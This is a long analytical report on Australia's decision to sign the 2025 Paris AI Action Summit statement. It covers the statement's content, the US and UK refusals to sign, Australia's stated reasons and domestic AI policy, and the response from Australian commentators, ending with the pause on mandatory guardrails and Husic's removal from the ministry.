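# Australia's decision to sign the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit statement

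## What the Paris statement says, who signed it and why the US and UK did not

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement) is a short political text that governments issued on 11 February 2025, at the close of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is not legally binding, and signatories face no penalty for ignoring it. Australia signed it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department), which handled AI policy and represented the country in Paris, announced the decision in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The United States and the United Kingdom, Australia's two closest security partners and the other members of the AUKUS defence pact, declined to sign.

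Paris was the third summit in a series. The UK government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the safety of advanced AI, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, listed the US, the UK and China among the signatories in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded that Australia was again a signatory.

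France co-chaired the third summit with India and changed both its subject and its scale. In *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli took the replacement of "safety" with "action" in the name as the clearest sign of a new focus on getting AI adopted. About 100 people from 30 countries attended the Bletchley summit, while more than 1,000 from over 100 countries attended the Paris one, and France secured investment pledges of more than €109 billion. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the change in direction a pivot to "boosterism". *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work.

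### What the text contains

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that the French presidency released on the day, has six numbered paragraphs. The third contains the six priorities that the signatories affirmed:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", taking international frameworks into account;
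- conditions in which AI innovation can thrive without market concentration;
- uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
- more international cooperation, to coordinate governance.

Three actions follow, the largest of which is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared public resources such as data, models, computing power and training. The text credits the launch to "founding members", and a footnote names nine: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Australia is not among them, so Caroli overstated what a signature involved in writing that the signatories had agreed to launch the platform.

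The signatories said they had discussed AI's power needs for the first time at one of these summits, and they welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. Climate Action reported that the agency planned to open it on 10 April. The signatories also recognised a need to know more about AI's effect on jobs and pointed to a voluntary network of national observatories, which Australia also joined.

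The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories state that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The paragraph does not cover testing advanced models before release, loss of human control or AI-assisted weapons. In *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, Carroll (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who attended the summit, as calling the promise to reach safety through an open and inclusive process "completely meaningless". Caroli reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign. A government could therefore have refused to sign out of concern for safety,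 and signing was weak evidence of such concern.

Another footnote limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as in line with the earlier summits. Because the statement does not cover military AI, signing it did not affect Australia's defence cooperation with the US and the UK.

The statement requires little of its signatories. It has no deadlines, no budget and no duty to report on progress, and a government could sign it without changing anything at home. The signatories "have affirmed" priorities, "recognize the need" for dialogue, "underline the need" for a global reflection, "take notes of" discussions elsewhere and "look forward" to later meetings. Where they mention future action, they mostly "keep" or "continue" doing something. The closest they come to an undertaking is a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international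 scientific panel. That commitment is "reaffirmed" rather than new, since both ideas come from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted.

One late edit went in the same direction. The Council of the EU (2025) circulated a draft under the same title on 7 February that matches the final text almost word for word. In the draft, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text, four days later, they only took note of efforts in other forums. It is unclear who wanted the change. The draft suggests that governments had a near-final text some days before they had to decide, which makes a hurried or accidental signature or refusal less likely.

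### Who signed

The copy of the statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The countries include all 27 EU member states and most of the governments that Australia deals with closely in its region: New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Of the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, Australia, Canada and New Zealand signed, while the UK and the US did not.

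China also signed, which surprised some observers, Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* for the German broadcaster DW. Australia had already signed a statement alongside China at Bletchley, but the US and UK had signed that one too.

Published totals range from 57 to 64, mostly because people counted different things at different times. The Élysée's first list has 73 numbered lines, of which 15 are organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The Canadian copy removes the duplicate, adds Cambodia and keeps only two of the organisations, both regional bodies, for a total of 60. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* counted only countries. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international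 AI declaration* gave 60 "countries", apparently by including the two regional bodies.

The higher figures probably reflect late signatures, since the Élysée told Reuters that more countries might join in the hours after the event (*US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*). Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gave 61 countries, and Climate Action added the two unions to reach 63. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, in the human resources magazine HCAMag, gave 64. Australia is on both official lists, so the discrepancy does not affect its position.

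### The American refusal

The US government did not explain on the day why it had not signed, according to Pineau and colleagues, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give its reasons. No formal explanation seems to have followed, but there is a speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

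Vance told the other leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four main points. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and the partner of choice for other countries. It believed that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It wanted AI free from "ideological bias" and would not let American AI become a tool of censorship. It would also pursue a "pro-worker growth path", in which AI makes workers more productive rather than replacing them.

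The sharpest passages of Vance's speech were about other governments. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data protection law, the GDPR. He said he had heard that some countries were thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and added that America "cannot and will not accept that". He also warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, without naming China.

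None of the four points was about the Paris statement, but Hallam presented the speech as explaining why the US had not signed. Tasioulas and colleagues also looked for possible reasons in the speech. They suggested that the statement's call for inclusive AI under international frameworks might strike some as the "ideological bias" Vance had in mind, and that its sustainability language might conflict with the energy supply he wanted for AI. They also found that both the statement and Vance opposed market concentration and favoured AI that benefits workers.

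Caroli gave a more specific account, writing that the US "reportedly chafed" at the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. This is plausible, because two of the words at issue are in the statement's title and the administration was campaigning against such vocabulary at home. The statement also imposed no duties, so any objection had to be to its language or to the idea of coordinating AI governance internationally at all. But the account is secondhand, and no American official put their name to it.

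### The British refusal

A UK government spokesperson told the BBC that the government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but felt that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports a second explanation from Downing Street, that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". On this account, as the Law Gazette noted, the British and American objections were nearly opposite, because the UK found the statement too vague while the US reportedly disliked what it contained. By signing, Australia was therefore not rejecting a position that its two allies shared.

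British ministers gave little more detail in public. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said on the day that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with", Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex. In a written answer on 7 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark said the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but had not reached agreement on all parts. In the House of Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the minister replying, offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the February wording almost exactly in answer to a different peer.

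Downing Street denied it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, "this is about our own national interest." Many people doubted it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered in Computer Weekly whether the UK objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Tasioulas and colleagues thought the refusal came partly from strategic alignment with the US and partly from an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the decision because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

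The UK certainly had a motive for following the US in not signing. President Trump had just decided on steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect the UK, and the BBC described a government anxious to stay on good terms with him. The UK's complaint about security is also a little odd, because the statement covered only civil uses of AI. According to its footnote, the earlier summits had taken the same approach, including the one Britain hosted.

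Other evidence supports the official account. According to Clark's list, the UK signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. Sustainability was reportedly one of the themes that put the Americans off, so a government set on copying Washington would probably have avoided that agreement too. Days after the summit, the UK also renamed its AI Safety Institute, the body that tests advanced models, as the AI Security Institute. This suggests that the emphasis on security was more than an excuse for the press. The case that the UK was aligning itself with Washington rests on timing and interest, and no official document or first-hand account of the decision supports it. Both explanations may be true, because a government that already found the text lacking in substance had little to lose by not signing and some goodwill to gain in Washington.

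## What the Australian government said about its reasons

The main official account of why Australia signed is a short notice on the website of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It quotes no minister, and only two of its sentences could count as reasons. The department wrote that the Paris statement "builds on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul Summit Declarations". It also wrote that the summit and the statement reaffirmed the need for a "multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach to AI governance", meaning one that involves companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Such an approach would allow AI to be human-centric, ethical, safe, secure, trustworthy and based on human rights.

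Neither reason is specific to Australia. The six qualities come from the Paris statement, in the same order. The remark about earlier summits echoes what the industry department wrote after the Seoul summit, that the documents from that meeting "build on the work of the Bletchley Declaration". The department may simply have reused a standard phrase and a line from the Paris statement.

Continuity may still have been a real reason. Australia had signed at both earlier summits, and a government that has done so needs more reason to stop than to continue. But the continuity was only partial, since the Paris statement covered safety in a single paragraph, and the department did not discuss the change of emphasis.

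### What Australia did at the summit

Most of the notice is about Australia's activities. The industry department wrote that Australia belonged to the steering committee and to the working groups that "led the summit outcomes". It did not say which parts of the outcomes Australia worked on, or whether Australian officials drafted any of the Paris statement.

Australia also worked on the summit's Trust in AI track, which aimed to improve three arrangements that came out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links Britain's institute with its counterparts abroad; the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review of the research; and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies. While in Paris, the Australians attended the network's second meeting. Australia was one of the network's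 ten founding members, so it had a practical stake in the safety work that started at the earlier summits, regardless of what the Paris statement left out.

Australia and Malaysia co-chaired official side events on building safe and responsible AI "in our region". Australia joined the network of observatories on AI and work, as well as a statement by the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse that called for gender to be an integral part of the summit. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, led its representation on that statement. The department also counted a domestic event, an AI leadership summit that its National AI Centre had hosted the previous October and that had official status as part of the run-up to Paris.

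On 11 February, Australia's privacy regulator also signed a declaration on AI and data protection with its British, French, Irish and South Korean counterparts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authorities from Australia, Korea, Ireland, France and United Kingdom signed*. The notice does not cover this declaration. The British government did not sign the summit statement, which Australia signed the same day.

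The department's notice did not mention that the US and the UK had declined to sign the Paris statement. The department must have written it after the summit, because it describes both days in the past tense, and by then the refusals were international news. The notice names the two countries only as fellow members of the safety institutes' network. It refers to "other signatories" without listing them, whereas after Bletchley Husic had named both countries among the signatories. The department may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to a difference with two allies, or it may have seen no reason to comment on other governments' decisions in a routine notice, and the wording doesn't favour either explanation.

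### Who represented Australia

The notice names two senior representatives: Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, and Lynette Wood, the Australian ambassador to France. A photograph caption adds Chelle Adamson, Hillary Halim and Georgia Lovell, without giving their positions. The notice does not name a minister, and there is no sign that one attended.

This was lower-level representation than at the Bletchley summit, which Husic attended with Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister. It was also lower than at the next summit, in India, where Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, signed an agreement with Canada, according to the industry department's *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*.

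Husic and Marles may have missed the Paris summit because Parliament was sitting, rather than because it mattered less to the government. The Australian House of Representatives (2025) recorded a sitting in Canberra from 10 am on 10 February, the summit's first day. Both were members of the House, and ministers are normally expected to be there when it sits. The government never gave this as the reason. The make-up of the delegation also does not show who decided to sign, since officials abroad act on instructions and a minister in Canberra could have approved the signature beforehand.

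### The policy behind the signature

Husic explained the Bletchley signature at much greater length than anyone explained the Paris one. Before he left for Britain in 2023, his office said in the industry department's *Visit to UK to discuss global collaboration on safe and responsible AI* that attending would reinforce Australia's "credibility and leadership" on responsible AI. In the announcement of the signature, Husic argued that developers should build safety and ethics into AI from the start rather than add them later.

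The fullest account is a radio interview, which the department published as *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*. When Lane suggested that the Bletchley Declaration had no policy goals, Husic replied that governments rarely came together to think about regulating technology, and that the summit confirmed the end of self-regulation by technology companies. He also hoped for "governments working in similar ways", instead of some doing nothing while others went too far.

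All but one of these arguments would also support signing a non-binding text like the Paris statement. In 2023 Husic presented the summit as part of a wider movement that included the United States, and he cited the executive order on AI safety that President Biden had issued that week. By February 2025 Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked that order. Australia could still sign to work with other governments, but it could no longer claim that the United States was moving in the same direction.

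At the time, the government was planning binding rules at home. In September 2024 Husic proposed mandatory guardrails, which would be legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. He described them in the industry department's *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*. Organisations would have to assess their systems' risks, plan how to manage them, and test the systems for safety. They would also have to be open about these processes and make it clear when people were dealing with AI. A person would have to be able to take over from the system, and someone would be accountable if it went wrong. Husic's example of a high-risk use was hiring, where AI had discriminated against people by race, gender or age.

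Husic said the government might implement the proposal by amending existing laws, passing framework legislation or writing a separate AI act. He would not yet say whether businesses that broke the rules would face fines. Consultation ran for four weeks and closed on 4 October, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024). In the meantime, businesses could follow a voluntary standard, which took effect immediately. Husic justified the standard with a survey in which around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third followed best practice.

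He connected the plan to the summits, recalling Bletchley as the point when a permissive attitude to technology had ended. He also repeated a rule of thumb he often used, to work with other countries where possible and regulate locally where necessary. In an earlier statement, also published by the industry department, he gave his reasoning, saying that Australian rules had to fit with those elsewhere because other countries had developed the technology and it crossed borders.

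On 11 November 2024, after Trump's election, a reporter asked Husic whether Trump's promise to repeal the Biden order would put pressure on Australia to regulate more lightly. The exchange is in the industry department's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra*. Husic said that the US might in time take a different approach and that he would "wait and see". But he also said that many other countries were acting on AI, that the Australian public expected its government to do the same, and that "we have a job we've said we'll do for the public".

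Another reporter said the prime minister had promised to continue with climate policy and free trade whatever the US did, and asked if the same was true of high-risk AI. Husic said work on the guardrails was continuing, but did not give a plain yes, and ended with his usual phrase, "harmonise where we can, localise where we have to". When a reporter asked if the government would stand firm if Trump wanted two other technology bills scrapped, Husic declined to speculate and said he preferred to work with other countries.

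These answers are the best evidence of how the responsible minister thought about differing from the United States on AI. He was prepared for Australia to take a different position, but he did not present this as defiance. He was talking about domestic law rather than summit statements.

Husic held to this position until shortly before Paris. In late January 2025 he said the government was in the "final stages" of settling its regulatory response, as Brookes reported in *'People have spoken'* for the technology news site InnovationAus. Signing a statement in favour of safe and trustworthy AI was consistent with that plan, and refusing would have been awkward to explain while Husic was promising stricter rules at home. The government paused the plan later in the year.

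The statement also fit the government's other AI policy aim, which was to get more benefit from the technology. In December 2024 the government had announced a National AI Capability Plan to help the industry grow, which the industry department expected to deliver towards the end of 2025. That same month Australia supported the Belgrade Declaration of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD. The declaration affirmed a commitment to the OECD's AI principles and to sharing the benefits of AI across the globe, according to the industry department's *Australia supports collaborative AI research through GPAI Belgrade Declaration*. Australia had now backed declarations at three international AI meetings in the fifteen months before Paris, so the officials involved may have seen a fourth as fairly routine.

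### The silence in Parliament

No Australian minister is known to have explained why Australia signed the Paris statement. Husic spoke to the media during those weeks, but apparently mostly about other subjects. The industry department's *Transcripts* lists 157 of his media appearances and speeches, only ten of them later than a December interview about the AI Capability Plan. In one of the ten, *Interview with Bridget Brennan, ABC News Breakfast*, from about 20 February, he discussed the rescue of the Whyalla steelworks, American tariffs and attacks on Muslim women, and was not asked about AI.

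Parliament had a good opportunity to ask about the government's reasons when the industry department appeared at Senate estimates on 27 February, sixteen days after the summit. At these hearings, senators question officials about how departments spend money and carry out policy. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Official Committee Hansard* (2025) lists the head of the department's technology division, its general manager for AI policy and the acting head of the National AI Centre among those attending. Senators may not ask officials for their opinions on policy, but the rules would have allowed this question because senators may ask for explanations of policy, including "when and how policies were adopted".

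Nobody seems to have asked about the signature at the hearing. The committee's summary of the day, *Additional Estimates 2024-25* (2025), lists fifteen topics under the department, from grants and the steelworks to liquefied natural gas and the staffing of the radioactive waste agency, and AI is not among them. The summary could have left out a passing question, so this is good evidence that the signature was not debated, but not proof that it never came up. Senators also had until 4 March to submit written questions. If an internal explanation exists, it is most likely in an answer to one of those or in departmental papers that someone could request under freedom of information law.

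A member of the House of Lords submitted a written question about the declaration the day after the summit, and the minister's answer of 26 February is on Parallel Parliament. Britain drew questions partly because it had refused to join some 60 other signatories, whereas signing a text without obligations usually attracts none. HCAMag had no Australian minister to quote, so it used the department's notice as Australia's position.

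### Reasons that the government did not give

Several other motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is circumstantial. The most obvious is that signing required almost no spending and almost no sacrifice of defence cooperation. This explains why Australia had little reason to refuse, but not why it wanted to sign. The UK refused even though the terms demanded equally little of it. Signing may also have risked annoying the Trump administration, but there is no public evidence of whether ministers considered this.

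Australia's part in preparing the summit is a more plausible explanation. A country on the steering committee has some influence over the result and would look odd disowning it. Australia had probably also seen the draft that circulated before the summit. Still, taking part did not oblige anyone to sign. The UK did not sign, although its minister said, in the answer that Parallel Parliament reproduced, that it had "worked incredibly closely with the French team" throughout.

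Regional ties probably had some influence on the decision. Most of Australia's close partners in the region signed, and the side events with Malaysia show that the department was using the summit to work with its neighbours. But Malaysia is not on the list of signatories, so Australia could evidently cooperate with a neighbour on AI without both countries signing the statement.

Husic's own words give the most support to one motive, keeping Australian policy compatible with that of other countries. He had given this as a reason for working internationally since at least 2023, and the government continued to give similar reasons after he left the ministry. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to a Senate inquiry into AI, which described its international work as a way to get Australian values into global norms and make rules interoperable for Australian industry.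 That is a general account of policy from fourteen months after Paris, and a government can easily fit an old decision to a later rationale. The Paris statement also contained no rules with which Australia could harmonise its own, so at most, signing kept Australia in the discussions where such rules might later take shape.

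## What Australian journalists and experts said

Few people in Australia wrote about the Paris statement, and those who did were mostly interested in JD Vance, the American refusal to sign and Europe's response. HCAMag reported Australia's signature, based on the industry department's notice. The only other journalist known to have mentioned the signature is Josh Robertson (2025), whose report for the public broadcaster ABC News, *US 'broligarchs' win AI concessions in European laws*, has one sentence on it: "Australia, a relative minnow on AI, signed it."

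The newspapers led with Vance's speech. *Vance puts Europe, China on notice over AI regulation* (2025), a wire story from the French agency AFP that ran in The Australian, listed China, France, Germany and India among the signatories but not Australia. Hans van Leeuwen's *AI Summit in Paris* (2025), in the Australian Financial Review, also opened with the speech. These were ordinary news judgements, since an American vice-president had just publicly rebuked allied governments.

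About a dozen people commented on the decision afterwards. They made several arguments about what a country of Australia's size should do when larger powers disagree over AI, but a group this small can't show what Australians in general thought.

### Following other countries' rules

Robertson focused mainly on the influence of American technology billionaires on European law, and he treated Australia as a country that would have to accept the result. He borrowed the term "international regulation-taker" for Australia from the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body. A regulation-taker's market is too small to affect the rules that global companies design their products around.

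Robertson used the "Brussels effect" to explain whose rules Australia might follow. Companies must meet the EU's conditions to sell to its 450 million people. Many find it cheaper to make one compliant product than a separate version for each country, so they sell the European version everywhere. Australians then get some of the protection of a law their parliament never passed. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne and a member of the government's expert advisory group on AI, told Robertson that complying was onerous, but that it won customers' trust and probably made it possible to sell in China too.

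The effect is weaker when companies can easily offer different versions in different places, as they often can with software. It also depends on the EU keeping its rules. Robertson reported that the European Commission shelved a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI only hours after Vance's speech. The German lawmaker Axel Voss blamed industry lobbyists, while Paterson thought the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had left everyone "spooked". The speech probably didn't cause the decision, since the Commission could hardly have prepared it in a few hours. Robertson warned that Australia might soften its own approach if Europe gave way under American pressure, a warning that doesn't depend on what caused this decision.

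This helps explain why Husic cared so much about harmonising Australian rules with those of other countries, but it explains less well why Australia signed the statement, because Australia would have been a regulation-taker either way.

Australia would not necessarily take all its rules from Europe. Paterson pointed out that the US could set the standard for AI in medical technology, because its Food and Drug Administration has a reputation for being stricter than its European equivalent. This matters to Australia, which makes little AI but a lot of medical technology. She also found some European AI law "onerous and overly prescriptive" and doubted that the regulator had the technical capacity to enforce all of it, but she was uncomfortable leaving American companies to regulate themselves. Australia therefore has good reason to stay on working terms with both the US and Europe.

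Paterson also noted that the Paris statement the US and the UK had refused to sign was mild, since it did not demand kill switches for rogue AI or an end to misinformation. If she was right, the refusals look more like political signals, and Australia's signature looks like a smaller step. Her seat on the advisory group may have given her some knowledge of the government's thinking, but Robertson did not quote her on why Australia signed.

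David Tuffley, who teaches applied ethics and cybersecurity at Griffith University, called warnings about existential risk "scaremongering" and compared AI to a team of talented interns who need supervision but get through a lot of work. He warned that elites would use AI to gain more wealth and power. The statement includes similar concerns about digital divides and market concentration, so someone with Tuffley's priorities could have signed it more comfortably than someone worried about losing control of advanced systems.

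In ABC News' *Resisting AI Hyper-Optimism* (2025), Barbara Barbosa Neves and Geoffrey Mead, sociologists at the University of Sydney, objected that the summit's organisers had given the main stage almost entirely to AI's benefits. Their own research had found that AI used in aged care tends to treat older people as costly, passive and uninterested in technology, and they wanted safeguards against such harm. They wrote that the Paris statement "lacked any concrete commitments or action", which is only a slight exaggeration, since the statement reaffirmed a commitment to a global dialogue. They also contrasted Vance's position with the EU's AI Act, a binding law. By that measure, Australia's domestic rules would be much better evidence of its position than its signature was.

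### The comparison with the Paris climate agreement

Jordan Guiao, director of responsible technology at the think tank Per Capita, asked whether the statement could achieve much without the United States. He compared it with the 2015 Paris climate agreement in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*, which InnovationAus ran on 24 February and Per Capita republished.

AI and climate change are politically similar problems. The US is central to both, and President Trump turned away from international cooperation on both within weeks of taking office. Guiao called the US the world's largest emitter, which is true of its total historical emissions, although China now emits more each year. He also argued that both agreements depend on governments with different interests acting in good faith, and that this approach was in doubt.

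The two documents are much less alike legally. The climate agreement is a treaty that requires its parties to submit national targets and report on their progress, though not to meet the targets. The parties also share a measurable goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Guiao could therefore point to evidence of failure, such as rising emissions and warming that passed 1.5°C in 2024. One year above that level does not breach the goal, which refers to a long-term average, but anyone can track that average. The AI statement has no target, so nobody can check progress on it in the same way.

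The two also differ in how the United States came to be outside them. Trump withdrew from the climate agreement after other governments had made plans that assumed US participation. The US never signed the AI statement, so the signatories knew from the first day that they would be working without it. Guiao may also have overestimated the statement's support. He wrote of "nearly 100 signatories", which is closer to the number of countries at the summit than to the number that signed.

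Guiao ended by asking whether Australia could keep copying the policies of larger nations or should invest much more in its own products, policies and "sovereign capabilities". This is a harder version of Robertson's point about regulation-taking. Copying is simple while the larger powers broadly agree, as they had at Bletchley. Once the US and the EU diverged, Australia had to choose which of them to copy, and that choice is itself a policy decision. Guiao did not mention that Australia had signed the statement, or discuss whether signing was such a choice.

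### A regional compact

Malki Opatha and Bart Hogeveen wrote about the same problem for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank in Canberra. *Trump's AI strategy puts the Indo-Pacific at a crossroads* (2025) describes the American refusal to sign as "a strategic shift rather than a diplomatic snub". They wrote that Washington wanted to keep its lead in AI "free from global constraints" because it saw the technology as a source of economic and military power.

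They were probably right about the administration's aims, since Vance had said much the same in Paris. But the US refusal to sign is weaker evidence of those aims than they suggested. Signing would not have constrained the US, so refusing mattered mainly as a message to other governments.

Opatha and Hogeveen were also sceptical of China, writing that there was "no guarantee that Beijing will follow through on its commitments", though the same is true of every other signatory. Their other evidence about China was stronger. According to ASPI's own tracker, Chinese institutions produced 36.5 per cent of the world's high-impact AI research between 2019 and 2023, against 15.4 per cent for American ones. These figures also count against Guiao's claim that most AI research comes from the US. China had also established itself in the bodies that set international technical standards, which probably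 gives it more influence over AI rules than signing a summit statement does.

They proposed a regional AI compact among "technology-mature" countries such as Japan, India, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. It would respect democratic values, promote responsible innovation and take account of AI's military uses. They argued that without something like it, these countries risked passively adopting rules that other powers had written to suit themselves.

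All five countries had just signed the Paris statement, so they had at least some agreed wording to start from. Agreeing on the military part would be much harder. Australia, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States and depend on it for much of their defence technology, while India is not an ally and guards its independence. Opatha and Hogeveen wanted a model that was "neither US-centric nor China-dominated", but they did not explain how three American allies would agree on military AI without the United States, or what members would have to do. They also thought a single global approach to governing AI was not feasible. On that view, a broad global text like the Paris statement would have little value, though that would not be a reason to refuse to sign one.

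### The case for siding with Washington

Nobody in Australian politics, business or the press is known to have argued in 2025 that Australia should have joined the US and the UK in refusing to sign, though several people held views that could have supported that argument.

Sandy Plunkett, founder of the consultancy Innovation Clearinghouse, wrote an opinion piece for the Australian Financial Review eight days after the summit. Adapting a familiar saying about national attitudes to technology, Plunkett (2025) wrote that America innovates, China imitates, Europe regulates and Australia "hesitates", and that only the American and Chinese approaches had won. The headline described Australia as drowning in AI regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the law at the time, because the mandatory guardrails were still a proposal.

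James Riley, the editorial director of InnovationAus, made a related complaint in May, after Husic had lost his place in the ministry. In *Ed Husic*, Riley argued that Husic's office had spent two years on quantum computing, including a $940 million investment in PsiQuantum, and had then concentrated on regulating AI instead of building an industry. He called the Paris summit "a shock" and thought it had made "dramatically clear" how far Australia had fallen behind.

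Some of the money that impressed Riley was only an aspiration. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of mobilising €200 billion for AI, but AFP reported that only €50 billion of it was to come from the EU's budget. Australia still had nothing comparable to announce. Riley's argument was about industry policy, however, and refusing to sign would not have brought Australia any investment. France signed and still attracted large pledges at the summit.

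The Opposition had set out its view of AI law a few months before the Paris summit. In their *Dissenting report* to a Senate inquiry, Coalition senators James McGrath and Linda Reynolds wrote that a general AI act should be "a last resort", for gaps that the government could not fill by amending existing laws. They cited submissions from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and DIGI, a technology industry group, which all wanted the government to look first at existing laws. But the senators also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" and described risks to privacy, copyright and national security at length. They could have accepted the Paris statement because it created no red tape, or dismissed it as a substitute for action. Neither they nor the business groups are known to have commented on the signature.

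People who wanted stricter rules also did not discuss the signature. In late March the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, in *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety*, criticised the government for pausing its plan for mandatory guardrails. The group called for an Australian AI institute on the basis that the government had signed the Seoul Declaration. It did not cite the Paris statement, which was only six weeks old. Campaigners normally cite any promise that helps their case, so the group may have thought the statement contained nothing useful.

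### The tariff exemption

Australia had reason to worry about offending Washington that week. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Trump early on 11 February, Canberra time, to ask for an exemption from new tariffs on steel and aluminium. According to InDaily Queensland's *Mixed tariff messages after PM's Trump call* (2025), the two agreed to say that an exemption was "under consideration". Trump soon signed an order for 25 per cent tariffs with "no exemptions", but promised to give "great consideration" to America's trade surplus with Australia. The request was therefore still open when Australia's name appeared on the Paris statement later that day.

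Some Australians already suspected the government of softening its technology policy to get the exemption. Ellen Ransley reported in *Government's online laws on the backburner* for The Nightly that in early February the Greens accused the government of delaying online safety reforms to please Trump and the technology billionaires around him. The communications minister's office replied that the government had already raised penalties and banned under-16s from social media.

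Better evidence came later in the month. The government had planned a levy on large digital platforms, which the platforms could reduce by making deals with Australian news companies. Michael Davis of the University of Technology Sydney wrote in *When the levy breaks* (2025) that the government paused work on the levy after Trump threatened tariffs against countries that imposed taxes, fines or other burdens on American technology companies.

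Trump's threat concerned measures that cost American companies money. The Paris statement imposed no such cost, so the government could back away from the levy and still regard the signature as safe. There is no record of ministers reasoning this way, and no Australian commentator is known to have connected the signature with the exemption. When Sally Sara of ABC Radio National interviewed the trade minister, Don Farrell, on 13 February, they discussed aluminium exports at length and then electoral reform. They did not mention AI, according to the transcript, the Minister for Trade's *Sally Sara, ABC Radio National* (2025).

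When the tariffs took effect in March, MiningNews reported in *US tariffs* that Australia did not get its exemption. There is no sign that signing the statement affected this outcome. The tariffs applied to steel and aluminium from every country, including the UK, which had refused to sign.

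## What Australia did afterwards

Over the next 21 months, the government did not consistently keep working towards rules for safe AI at home, as would be expected if the signature expressed a settled policy. Nor did it consistently differ from the United States and the United Kingdom, or cooperate with them less, as would be expected if the signature marked a break with them. Later conduct also cannot show what ministers wanted in February 2025, because the responsible minister lost his job three months after the summit, and by 2026 the government was dealing with more powerful AI and new American policies.

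### The pause on mandatory guardrails

By late March 2025, about six weeks after the Paris summit, the government had paused the mandatory guardrails that Husic had been close to settling in January. Riley, in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*, blamed an American administration "headed in the opposite direction". Another explanation is that an election was due by May, which left little time to pass a complicated bill.

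Labor won the election, but Husic lost his place in the ministry in a factional deal. He later told a conference panel that Australia should have its own AI act, though he doubted the government would pass one that term, InnovationAus reported.

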